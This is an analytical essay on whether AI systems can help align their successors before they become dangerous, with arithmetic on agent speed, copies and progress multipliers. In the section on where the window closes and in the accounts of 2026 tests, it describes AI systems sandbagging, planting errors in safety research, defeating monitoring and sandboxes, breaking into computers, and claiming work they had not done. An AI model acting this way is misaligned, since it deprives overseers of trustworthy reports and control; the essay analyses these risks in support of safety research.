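# How the Speed of AI Researchers Shortens the Time for Bootstrapping Alignment

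## The plan to have AI systems help align their successors

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing it as the systems become more capable. Bootstrapping alignment is a strategy in which people take AI systems that they trust well enough, have them do alignment research on more capable successors, and then repeat the step with those successors. The strategy appeals to researchers who doubt that people can solve the whole problem unaided before someone builds a superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than any human.

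One objection to the strategy is that an AI system that can do a researcher's job can probably do it much faster than a person, and can work on making AI more capable as readily as on making it safe. The period when such systems are useful for alignment research but cannot yet cause a catastrophe might therefore last only months of calendar time, or even weeks.

### Why human oversight weakens

Much of chatbot alignment depends on people judging a model's output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rated highly. This works well where people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reported that people preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, to an ordinary language model a hundred times larger.

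According to the same document, the weak point of RLHF is its assumption that people can accurately evaluate the work. That assumption becomes shaky when the task is, say, to find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper. A model whose raters cannot check its answers may learn to tell them whatever they want to hear. If systems were much smarter than people, raters would be unable to check most of the work that mattered.

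Researchers hope to push this limit back with scalable oversight, methods in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. In one OpenAI experiment, a model wrote critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found 50% more flaws on average. The gain held even for summaries that people had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong. This is encouraging, but summaries are much easier to evaluate than research that no human fully understands. OpenAI also warned that an assistant's subtle biases could grow as people rely on it more.

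### From Leike's proposal to Carlsmith's essay

In March 2022, Jan Leike proposed what he called a minimal viable product for alignment in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, the blog he wrote while working on alignment at OpenAI. In start-ups, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike suggested that human researchers might be unable to solve alignment completely, but that they might not have to. They could aim for an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning the next one.

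Such a system would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It also would not need perfect alignment or access to the open internet. It would be useful even if only some of its suggestions were good, provided that people could pick those out. For this last point, Leike relied on the claim that judging an alignment idea is easier than coming up with one. He added that if people could not recognise a good proposal even with AI help, they would also fail to adopt good proposals by humans. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers to leave the work to human researchers, but it does not show that people can recognise good proposals.

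Leike also saw the problem from which the argument about time starts. He wrote that the system he wanted might be close to "a system that accelerates AI progress faster than alignment progress", since most of the daily work in the two fields is alike. His answer was that the automation of machine learning research was very likely coming anyway, so his project would not change the overall pace. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, an early critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, found this answer confusing. If he was right, the project is not to blame for the acceleration, but the acceleration still determines how much time the project has.

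By August 2022, OpenAI had made the idea part of its strategy. Training AI systems to do alignment research was the third of the strategy's three parts, after human feedback and AI-assisted evaluation. OpenAI expected its researchers to spend more and more of their effort reviewing alignment research done by AI systems instead of producing their own. It also conceded that even the least capable models able to help might be too dangerous if not properly aligned, in which case its own systems would be of little use for this research.

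A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. The team's first goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". To do this, OpenAI planned to develop a training method that still works on tasks people struggle to evaluate, check the resulting model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and then test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the checks detect them.

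In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview from the same summer, Leike told Daniel Filan how the bootstrapping would go from there. He expected AI systems to take over one kind of task after another, such as writing the code for an experiment or suggesting what to try next, rather than replace researchers one by one. People would concentrate on the remaining tasks. A human-level system would first work out how to align the next version of itself, before taking on superintelligence. That version could then use its greater ability to help align the one after it. After both leaders had left, OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, before the four years were up.

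Joe Carlsmith (2025) defended the plan most carefully, in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He adopted Leike's term and required a full automated alignment researcher to safely perform all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He then compared two routes to an aligned superintelligence, one that uses only human labour and one that builds the automated researcher first.

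He argues that building a system that can do top-level alignment research is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could itself do that research. If people could manage the harder task alone, they could manage the easier one, and would then have fast, plentiful help for the rest. People might also be able to build the automated researcher even if they could never have built an aligned superintelligence by themselves. Either way, building the automated researcher first looks at least as good as trying to build an aligned superintelligence directly.

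That conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because the detour gains little if nearly all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence lies in the first step. Carlsmith considers this possible but doubts it, since he expects superintelligent abilities to bring problems of their own. The comparison also doesn't show whether the second route can be finished in time, and he lists running out of time as one way to fail even after the first step succeeds.

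According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, every major AI company now has a version of this plan, and Anthropic has built teams of Claude-based automated researchers that propose ideas and run experiments on well-specified alignment problems.

### The argument about time

Calendar time is time as people and institutions experience it, as distinct from the amount of thinking an AI system does in that time. In *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* (2023), Lukas Finnveden illustrates the difference by supposing that a model produces 50 tokens (pieces of words) a second and that a chain of ten tokens does the work of one second of a researcher's thought. The model would then think five times as fast as the researcher. It would also run day and night, while people work about eight hours a day, so it would do fifteen months of a researcher's work in one calendar month. Finnveden says he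 more or less made up the number of tokens, so the calculation is not a forecast.

The fifteen in his example is a serial speed, meaning that one AI system completes steps that must be done in sequence fifteen times faster than a person. Running copies of the system in parallel adds labour but doesn't speed up any single chain of thought.

The progress multiplier, *m*, measures how fast AI itself is improving, which neither of these quantities measures directly. It is the current rate of progress in AI capabilities divided by the rate in a reference period when AI systems gave researchers little help. If *m* is 5, developers make five times as much progress in a calendar year as they did in the reference period.

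A baseline year is the amount of progress developers made in one calendar year at the old rate. It measures progress rather than time, much as a light-year measures distance.

The window is the period in which AI systems can do valuable alignment research but cannot yet cause a catastrophe that people could not stop. Its width, *D*, is the capability progress between its start and end, measured in baseline years. If *m* is constant, the window lasts *D*/*m* calendar years. A window one baseline year wide lasts a year when *m* is 1, about five weeks when *m* is 10, and 18 days when *m* is 20. If *m* rises during the window, the window ends sooner than it would have at the starting value.

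With these terms the argument has six steps:

1. The window has a limited width. AI systems become useful for alignment research at one level of capability and uncontrollably dangerous at a higher one, with only so much progress between the two.
2. AI researchers work many times faster than people.
3. Their speed carries over into capability progress, so the progress multiplier becomes large.
4. So the window is short in calendar time.
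5. Some steps that safety needs take human time, because people have to understand a result, judge it or authorise what happens next.
6. So those steps may not fit into the window unless developers deliberately slow capability progress, which is known as pacing.

Step 4 follows arithmetically from the first three, so the disputes are about those three. The third premise is easy to accept too quickly, because a researcher who thinks fifteen times faster does not finish fifteen times sooner if most of the time is spent waiting for something else. Any part of research that AI labour does not speed up becomes a bottleneck. Leike, talking to Filan, raised the worry that an automated researcher could simply improve its own capabilities. He answered that large training runs, one such bottleneck, usually take a few months, so people could use the existing model for months before a much more capable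 one arrived. If that holds, the window lasts at least as long as a training run. It would not hold if AI researchers found ways to improve models without long runs.

Steven Byrnes made an early case for the fifth premise in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* (2023). He was arguing against people who wanted to leave safety work until powerful systems were nearly ready, on the grounds that researchers would know more by then. Byrnes agreed that they would, but argued that much of the work does not go ten times faster with ten times the staff. He thought clarifying basic concepts would probably take years, and winning broad agreement on the results could take years more. Byrnes was writing about hiring people. AI researchers with a high serial speed would avoid some of these delays, but not the time it takes to persuade humans.

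Defenders of the plan could answer that people need not slow the research down. Carlsmith describes an arrangement where automated research proceeds without waiting for people, who evaluate the results as they appear and step in only when they find a problem. But they have to find the problem before it is too late, and the faster the research runs, the less calendar time they have to do so.

Carlsmith accepts most of the sixth step. He values automated alignment research partly because it can keep pace with automated capability research, which makes holding capabilities back somewhat less necessary. But he considers it extremely dangerous to do this work frantically while AI systems are rapidly improving AI systems, and he wants the extra time as well. Finnveden reaches a similar position through a different argument. He says a cautious group with a lead over its rivals could stop advancing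 capabilities at the right moment and use the lead to work on alignment.

Forecasts of how short this time will be range from months to years. Finnveden wrote in 2023 that once AI systems speed up alignment research more than threefold, superintelligence will be years or months away. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a contributor to the Superalignment announcement, expected automated researchers to compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, forecasts that decades of scientific and technological development, not only in AI, will fit into years or months. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that uncontrollably powerful superintelligence might follow the automation of AI research by perhaps a year or less.

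These statements are all about months and years. Leike came closest to talking about weeks when he told Filan that game-playing systems such as AlphaGo had improved a lot "week over week", and that keeping up with a similar takeoff would require automated researchers able to do thousands of years of work every week. He was describing a rate of improvement and didn't say how long the whole stage would last.

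Dividing the window's width by *m* gives a figure in weeks only if the multiplier is large and the window is fairly narrow. Aschenbrenner's decade of algorithmic progress in a year would mean an *m* of 10 if all capability progress sped up as much as algorithms did. At that speed, a window one baseline year wide would last the five weeks given above, and a window three baseline years wide would last almost four months.

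## When AI researchers are useful and when they become dangerous

Two people can agree about what every AI system can do and still disagree about the width of the window, because they place its start and end at different levels of ability.

### Where the window might open

The most lenient criterion for usefulness is that AI systems speed up human researchers. A person still picks the question, designs the study and judges the result, while the system writes code, searches the literature or runs experiments. AI systems already meet this criterion, so by this standard the window has opened. In a 2026 test described below, AI agents did nearly all the engineering for two research projects by themselves.

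A stricter criterion is that AI systems do whole projects under direction. A person supplies the question and gets back a study worth building on, without planning each experiment. The amount of research then depends much less on how many people can carry it out, and more on how many can judge the results.

The strictest of the three requires AI systems to match top human experts unaided. This is close to Carlsmith's standard for an automated alignment researcher, and it includes choosing the questions and noticing when finished projects do not add up to a plan. He distinguishes this from hand-off, when people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe or good. An expert-level system, and in principle a much better one, could still work under human supervision.

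A system may also become useful for some alignment research long before it is useful for the rest. Carlsmith separates empirical work, which looks to him like normal science, from conceptual work, where people often have little to go on except thinking about the argument. He is more hopeful about automating empirical work first, and then using the automated empirical work to test ways of evaluating conceptual work.

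### Where it might close

The period when AI researchers are useful but not yet dangerous might end when a system becomes able to mislead its evaluators without their noticing. It might plant a subtle error in a safety result or deliberately perform below its ability (sandbagging). Even if this caused no immediate harm, people could no longer tell sound research from sabotaged research, and they might use sabotaged research to train the next system.

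Another is the point at which a system could defeat its safeguards, meaning its developer's monitoring, access limits and isolated test environments. Defeating them would be serious but not necessarily final, since people might still be able to shut down the servers, change the passwords and repair the damage.

The window ends at the latest when AI systems could overpower society, meaning that governments, companies and other AI systems together could not stop them. Only this criterion fully matches the definition of the window. But a developer who waited for it would have no margin for error, so a cautious developer might treat either of the lesser abilities as the end. Those abilities could arrive in either order. A system that is very good at hacking might break out of a test environment before it could fool an expert about its alignment, while a system with little hacking skill might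 fool the expert first.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose AI systems start to speed up human researchers at year 0, measured in baseline years of progress. They can do whole projects at year 1 and match top experts at year 2. They can mislead evaluators at year 1.5, defeat safeguards at year 2.5 and overpower society at year 4. The window then has the following widths, in baseline years:

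| The window opens when AI systems can… | …and closes when they can mislead evaluators | …defeat safeguards | …overpower society |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed up human researchers | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| do whole projects under direction | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| match top experts unaided | empty | 0.5 | 2 |

Depending on where the window is taken to start and end, the same AI systems can give a window of four baseline years or none at all. With a constant progress multiplier of 10, four baseline years would last almost five months and half a baseline year would last 18 days. A lenient starting point probably adds more calendar time than this suggests, because the multiplier is lower early on, but AI systems also help the least during that extra time.

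If AI systems learn to fool their evaluators before they can do expert work, people could still ask them for such work, but they couldn't rely on checking the answer and would need some other reason to trust it.

### The claim that the window is empty

Some pessimists think the window between useful and dangerous is empty whatever numbers one puts in. In *On AGI Ruin*, Zvi Mowshowitz condensed part of the pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky's case into "Weak systems won't get it done." Here "it" meant a pivotal act, something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an unsafe AI system. The same reasoning applies to alignment research. To solve alignment, a system would have to understand how minds come to have goals and predict how something smarter than itself would behave when nobody could correct it. A system that good at understanding minds could also predict its overseers and plan around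 them. On this view, a developer could not build a system able to solve alignment without also giving it the dangerous abilities.

Carlsmith expects the abilities to arrive in a more favourable order. He thinks that AI systems able to cause a loss of control would also be able to do top-level alignment research, partly because rogue systems would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for themselves. So someone would probably have systems capable of expert alignment research for at least some period before any loss of control. That period could be very short, and people would also have to get the systems to do the research safely, which Carlsmith treats as a separate difficulty.

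His reasoning works best for systems whose abilities are fairly even. An uneven system could do a lot of damage with one skill. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during security tests, although none had shown that it could do expert alignment research. Those break-ins could have been stopped, but they show that an AI can pose a limited danger before it is fully useful.

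Another reply to the pessimists is that an AI system's danger depends on its access and oversight as well as its ability. The same model is much less dangerous on a closed network, with other models checking its actions, than with an administrator's password and an open internet connection. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can radically improve safety but are not yet capable enough to disempower humanity "given our countermeasures". Better countermeasures can therefore extend the sweet spot. If developers secure their data centres and software companies fix security flaws in their products, a system needs more ability to do the same harm. Early AI systems could do some of this work. Even so, Carlsmith is unsure that people will benefit from the sweet spot, and especially unsure that they will benefit for long.

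Tight restrictions can delay the point at which an AI researcher becomes useful as well as the point at which it becomes dangerous. An alignment researcher has to run experiments, change training code and read published work, and a system that is allowed to do none of this is safer partly because it is less useful. Defences that leave the researcher free to work, such as better monitoring or fewer flaws in the surrounding software, are more likely to widen the window between the two points.

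The pessimists may also be asking too much of the first useful system. In bootstrapping, it only has to help align its immediate successor, not a superintelligence. Much depends on whether the alignment problem can be divided into steps that a safe system can manage and people can check. Weaker systems can contribute a great deal if most of the work extends methods researchers already know, but if the solution requires one deep insight that nobody could recognise in advance, even many useful smaller results may not bring it closer.

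The pessimists are, by definition, close to right about hand-off. If people let AI systems carry on safety research without being able to correct them, those systems could presumably take over if they wanted to, so people can no longer rely on them being incapable of it. People have to find good reasons to trust the systems before the window closes, because better safeguards can postpone hand-off without making it safe.

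### One system or thousands of copies

All these criteria apply to "a system", but the danger also depends on how many copies of it are running and how fast they work. Suppose that one AI system working at human speed finds a serious unknown flaw in widely used software every two months. This is manageable because people have time to repair each flaw before the next one turns up. Now suppose the developer runs a thousand copies that are no cleverer than the original but work ten times as fast. In one day they do 10,000 days of searching, or about 27 years' worth, and find more than 160 flaws.

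The calculation overstates the result because it assumes that the copies never duplicate one another's work and that there are always more flaws to find. Some tasks are also much harder to divide among copies than searching through code. A thousand competent researchers may not have the idea that one exceptional researcher would have, and running more copies of an old model doesn't make the model better.

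Copies also help alignment research, because they can run many experiments at once. More copies therefore make both ends of the window come earlier, and whether it widens or narrows depends on which end moves more. There is some reason to expect the dangerous end to move more, which would narrow the window. An attacker searching for software flaws can divide the work easily and finds out at once whether an attack succeeds. Alignment research is harder to divide, and its results often take a long time to judge.

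One system working at human speed seems harmless partly because a person can read most of what it produces. Nobody can read the output of a thousand fast copies, so the reasons for trusting one of them do not automatically apply to the group.

It makes sense to use "human-level" for the ability of a single copy and to judge danger by the whole group, including its size, speed and permissions, because a group of human-level researchers can have far more than human-level effects. The developer at least controls how many copies run on its own computers. It could also have some of them look for software flaws before an attacker finds them, although people would still have to install the fixes.

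### A test on unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far of how close AI systems are to doing whole projects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an AI agent. They then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the agents' work. The answers were not yet public, so the agents could not look them up, and the graders had spent months on the same problems.

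One question was fairly directly about alignment. The agent had to find out whether researchers can split a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by adjusting the model's weights. Personas affect, among other things, how readily a model cheats during training. The other question was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data has become materially less accurate, before anyone knows the right answers for the new data.

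Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate allowance for computing power, its own virtual machine and access to the open web. The team originally gave the agents 120 hours, then extended the limit to 144 hours (six days) because both agents had rated their own drafts below the bar for acceptance.

The graders rejected both papers, giving the one on personas a 2 and the one on the alarm a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Yet the agents had searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, and the team stepped in to fix one software bug. The graders also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches.

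The agents did worse once those ideas ran into difficulties. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within fourteen hours and then argued that no alarm of the intended kind could work. Its grader called the step from a few failed attempts to that general conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses as the human graders, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

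By mid-2026, AI agents met the lenient criterion for the start of the window, but these two agents failed the criterion about whole projects. They mainly lacked the judgement to see that a line of work was failing and start again. This is a problem for bootstrapping because a human supervisor would have to supply that judgement, which takes human time.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI agent had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated the question about the alarm with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the result was specific to one model. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes, although it found more realistic data.

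The result also applies only to open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues list an Anthropic project in which parallel agents improved a method for training a stronger model under a weaker model's supervision, and reportedly did better than humans in a limited comparison. This is also alignment research, but the agents could measure their progress with a score. For problems of this kind, the window may open considerably earlier.

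*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) objects that tests of research agents go out of date quickly, because an older model's score is weak evidence of how a newer one would perform. This is a reasonable objection to the test by Kirgis and colleagues, which ran mainly on Opus 4.8. They planned to repeat it with newer models and more papers, but had apparently not published any results by early October 2026.

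The nearest substitute is a larger test, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026), which included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and specified what a successful one must contain. Nine agents each attempted all 15, with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity checks, often because an agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that conflicted with its own records.

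The subjects were mostly in natural science, and a single missing file was enough to fail a paper, so this does not replicate the earlier test. Still, Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness when they read 64 of the agents' work records. In 34 of them, the agent had noticed that it was missing a requirement and carried on anyway. The newer models did better. Opus 4.8 satisfied 60% of the conditions specific to each project and Astra satisfied 84%, although Astra was also the grader.

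To match top experts unaided, an agent would have to choose good questions as well as answer them. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions, and two other AI models reviewed the five resulting papers. One rated all five good enough for a workshop, while the other's reviews were less certain. Neither clearly recommended any of them for the main track of a conference, and both rated the papers much higher on correctness than on novelty.

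## How fast an AI researcher works

In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents spent at most six days on questions that had occupied the graders for months, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, so this doesn't make them fast researchers. Even if the papers had been good, the comparison would have been unclear, because "many times faster" can mean four different things. The most striking figures usually come from multiplying two or three of them.

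### Speed, hours, copies and waiting

Finnveden's serial speed of 15 is the product of a factor of five for faster thinking and a factor of three for longer hours. The factor of three leaves out weekends. If they are included, a system that runs all 168 hours of the week works 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour week.

A developer can also run more copies in parallel. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the heaviest users of the coding agent Codex inside the company regularly used more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day. Each of them must have had at least three agents working at once.

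The total time a task takes, including the waiting, is often what matters in the end. A project might take a person ten weeks, with six spent thinking and writing code and four spent waiting for experiments to run. An AI system that thinks 30 times as fast and never stops would do the six weeks' work in about eight hours. The experiments would still take four weeks, so the project would finish only about two and a half times as fast. Extra copies of the system would help only if some of the experiments could run at the same time.

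### Converting tokens into human speed

Estimates of serial speed usually start from the number of tokens a model produces each second. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) made such estimates for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. He equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed, which assumes that a person thinks at ten words a second.

An English word averages about one and a third tokens, so a system that produces 400 tokens a second, slightly fewer than Dean expects for late 2027, writes about 300 words a second, or 30 times his human rate. Running all week, it also works 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. One copy therefore does 30 × 4.2 = 126 human working weeks of thinking in a calendar week, or almost two and a half years' worth.

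The arithmetic is sound, but the figure of ten words a second is little more than a convention. People speak at two or three words a second, and if they thought at that speed, the same system would be at least 100 times as fast as a person. But much human thinking doesn't happen in words. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a forum post, attributes good ideas and clever jokes to the unconscious mind, which makes new connections in parallel, in a way nobody has managed to write down as a series of steps. Another post, *Comments on "AI 2027"*, points out that a leap of mathematical intuition takes a person only a few seconds. If an AI system had to write 10,000 tokens of failed attempts to reach the same idea, it would need 25 seconds at 400 tokens a second, which is longer than the mathematician would take.

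AI systems may also need more steps for ordinary work, such as trying an approach several times, rereading their own code or having another copy check the answer. A system that writes 300 words a second is only three times as fast as a person if it needs ten times as many words to reach the same conclusion.

For reading, the conversion instead underestimates the model's speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* explains that a model processes all its input tokens in parallel, then produces its answer one token at a time. It can therefore read a long paper much faster than it could write one. The figure of 30 makes most sense for work in which the system writes out roughly the reasoning a person would go through, at roughly the same length. Much of the work in a research project is not of this kind.

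### Fewer fast copies or more slow ones

A developer can't choose the speed and the number of copies independently, because both depend on how quickly the chips can read from memory. To produce a token, a chip has to read the whole model. One reading can serve many copies, but the chip must also read each copy's KV cache, the record of the text that copy has processed so far. Adding copies to a chip therefore gives it more to read at every step, which slows each copy down.

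Dean gives the example of a specialised chip that he expected AI companies to have in 2027. The chip can read 720 terabytes a second. Its memory holds a model with ten trillion parameters, which takes up 5 terabytes, and the records of 440 copies of the model, which take up another 11. The chip reads all 16 terabytes each time it generates one token for every copy, so each copy generates 45 tokens a second (720 ÷ 16). A thousand of these chips would run 440,000 copies.

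The developer could instead spread each model over ten chips and use it to run only ten copies. Together the ten chips read 7,200 terabytes a second, and each step requires reading only about 5.3 terabytes, so each copy generates about 1,350 tokens a second. The same thousand chips then run only 1,000 copies.

| Copies on 1,000 chips | Tokens a second for each copy | Multiple of human speed, at ten words a second | Tokens a second in total |
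|---|---|---|---|
| 440,000 | 45 | about 3.4 | 19.8 million |
| 1,000 | 1,350 | about 100 | 1.35 million |

Each fast copy works 30 times as fast as a slow one, but the fast copies together produce only about a fifteenth as much as the slow ones together. Using fast copies could still make sense for a long proof, or for a decision that holds up everything else. Slow copies would be better for searching a large codebase for errors, because many of them can divide the work.

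Dean guessed that a leading company would choose something in between. He forecast 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second (about 17 times human speed) for early 2027, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second (about 32 times human speed) for the end of that year. Running them would take only 6% of the company's computing power. The increase comes partly from additional chips and partly from the models themselves, which he expects to shrink to a fifth of their size without losing ability. His summary of the same forecast gives about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. That would be more than two and a half times as much thinking as in his detailed figures, so these numbers are imprecise even within one forecast.

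The trade-off between the speed and number of copies already exists with current chips. According to Epoch AI, a current Nvidia rack of 72 chips reads 576 terabytes a second, which is 80% of the figure for Dean's imagined chip, and Nvidia has sold about 48,000 such racks. Epoch AI assumes that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second. By Dean's conversion, this is about 2.6 times human speed, or 11 times once the longer hours are included. But the 35 tokens are an assumption about acceptable service, and Epoch AI uses the open model Kimi K2.6 as a stand-in for the leading companies' own models. A company could give its internal researchers faster copies if it were willing to run fewer of them.

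Specialised chips make higher speeds possible, but they are expensive. Dean lists the Cerebras WSE-3, a processor made from a whole silicon wafer, which reads 21,000 terabytes a second. That is almost 6,000 times as fast as Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2024. But the WSE-3 holds only 44 gigabytes, so the 5-terabyte model in Dean's example would need at least 114 of them. At his price of $2–3 million each, they would cost more than $200 million. Small models are much easier to run at such speeds, so a developer may have to choose between a very fast researcher and a very capable one.

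### How much research labour tokens could buy

Finnveden used token counts to estimate the size of a whole AI workforce. He imagined a developer that trains a model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023, then runs copies of it on the same chips. He estimated that the copies would produce about 20 million tokens a second. He also assumed that 100 tokens, split into ten parallel streams of ten tokens each, do as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's work.

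From this he concluded that each month of a cautious developer's lead over its rivals would be worth 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. His assumptions actually imply 40,000 researchers, because ten streams at his speed of 50 tokens a second use 500 tokens a second, and 20 million divided by 500 is 40,000. He seems to have included the longer working hours when he calculated the 15 months, but not when he calculated the total labour that he divided by 15.

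The figure of 100 tokens per second of research was a guess, and its uncertainty matters far more than a factor of three. If one second of research took 1,000 tokens instead, spread over ten times as many streams, the estimate would fall from 40,000 researchers to 4,000. Finnveden also calculated that a model trained with a thousand times as much computing power, in four months instead of a year, could run in a hundred times as many copies. His estimate is more useful for showing how the result depends on its assumptions than for the result itself.

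Finnveden also called the idea of replacing whole researchers unrealistic, because AI systems and people are good at different things. He thought it might be better to assume that developers automate one task at a time and can then do as much of it as they like for very little money. Such a laboratory could have all the code it needed and still lack good judgement about which experiments to run. He added that it is harder to be confident that a system is safe than to have a safe one. A careful developer might therefore leave some of this AI labour unused.

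The podcast 80,000 Hours gave a similar picture in its introduction to a 2025 interview with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It described two scenarios. In the faster one, a company that has automated its own work has the equivalent of 20,000 top researchers, each working 50 times faster than a human. In the other, equally brilliant AI researchers spend their time waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

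Greenblatt's 20,000 researchers, each working at 50 times human speed, do as much work as a million people. Finnveden's assumptions give a surprisingly close total of 600,000 people, but he assumes more researchers, each working much more slowly. The difference in speed matters for any problem whose steps must be done in order. A million people working at human speed would need 50 weeks for a chain of reasoning that one of Greenblatt's researchers could finish in a week.

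### The agents at work in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish counts of the agents they use. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That is more agents than there are researchers in Greenblatt's scenario, but the count doesn't show how fast they work. People also stayed closely involved. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

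Many of these agents may have been idle. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) quotes another Anthropic report, which found that Claude sessions are idle about 80% of the time because they need human input. If the 30,000 agents include idle ones, perhaps 6,000 were working at any given moment. Even an infinitely fast agent would shorten a session that is 80% idle by only a fifth.

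OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the running time of agents, not their number, in standard workdays of eight hours. By mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues give a figure of 5.7 for November, which is about 46 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) also gives 5.7, but for each researcher per calendar day. For people who work five days a week, that would be about eight agent workdays per human workday.

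5.7 agent workdays are not equivalent to the work of 5.7 extra researchers, because the measure leaves out how fast an agent works and how good its work is. Eight hours of running time could contain far more reasoning than a person could do in a day. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time when writing software for running models. Some work that looked finished contained mistakes that took people a long time to fix.

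Failures and checking can cancel most of the advantage of a high serial speed. An agent that works 30 times as fast as a person can attempt a task that would take the person six hours in 12 minutes. If each attempt has a 35% chance of success, the agent needs about three attempts on average, or a little over half an hour. But if a person then needs an hour to check each attempt, the whole task takes almost three and a half hours, which is less than twice as fast as without the agent. This calculation also underestimates the time, because an agent that has failed a task once is more likely than average to fail it again.

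OpenAI also defines human researchers broadly in its ratio, counting everyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Agents also do a different mix of work from human researchers. Between January and August, most kinds of research task made up a growing share of the agents' output, but high-level planning remained a minimal part. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

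Even so, agent time is growing quickly. Infobae reports that the October figure was eleven times that of May. Researchers can produce this growth by running more agents for longer, even if no agent thinks faster. Two-thirds of them ran at least four agents at once at their busiest. Spending was also very uneven. TechRadar gives a median of $2,400 a day per researcher in October, but $23,000 at the 90th percentile. An average of 5.7 can therefore include many people running a few agents and a small number running many.

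## How much faster research makes AI progress

AI companies' agents already work more hours than the researchers who direct them, but a developer can multiply those hours without getting better models much sooner. The progress multiplier, *m*, also depends on the work agents can't speed up and on how hard the next improvement is to find.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

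Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI researchers do their part of it 50 times as fast as people. If their part is half of the project, it shrinks from 50 days to one. The other half still takes 50 days, so the project takes 51 days, which is only about 2 times faster. If AI researchers can do 90% of the work, the project takes 11.8 days, which is about 8.5 times faster. If they can do 99%, it takes just under three days, which is about 34 times faster.

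Once AI researchers work 50 times as fast as a person, making them even faster achieves little. In the 90% case, doubling their speed to 100 times that of a person raises the overall speed-up from 8.5 to 9.2, and infinite speed would raise it only to 10. Keeping their speed at 50 times and halving the slow part from ten days to five would raise it from 8.5 to 14.7.

The law can underestimate the gain because it assumes that a project's steps stay the same. Researchers can reorganise a project around the steps that have become fast. For example, they might have agents write ten versions of a program instead of holding a meeting about which one to write.

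Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, which suggests that much of the delay comes from waiting for people. The faster the model, the more removing that wait speeds up a session. If Claude works for two hours and waits for eight, removing the wait makes the session five times faster. With a model that works ten times as fast, the session would take 8.2 hours with the same wait but only 12 minutes without it, which is 41 times faster.

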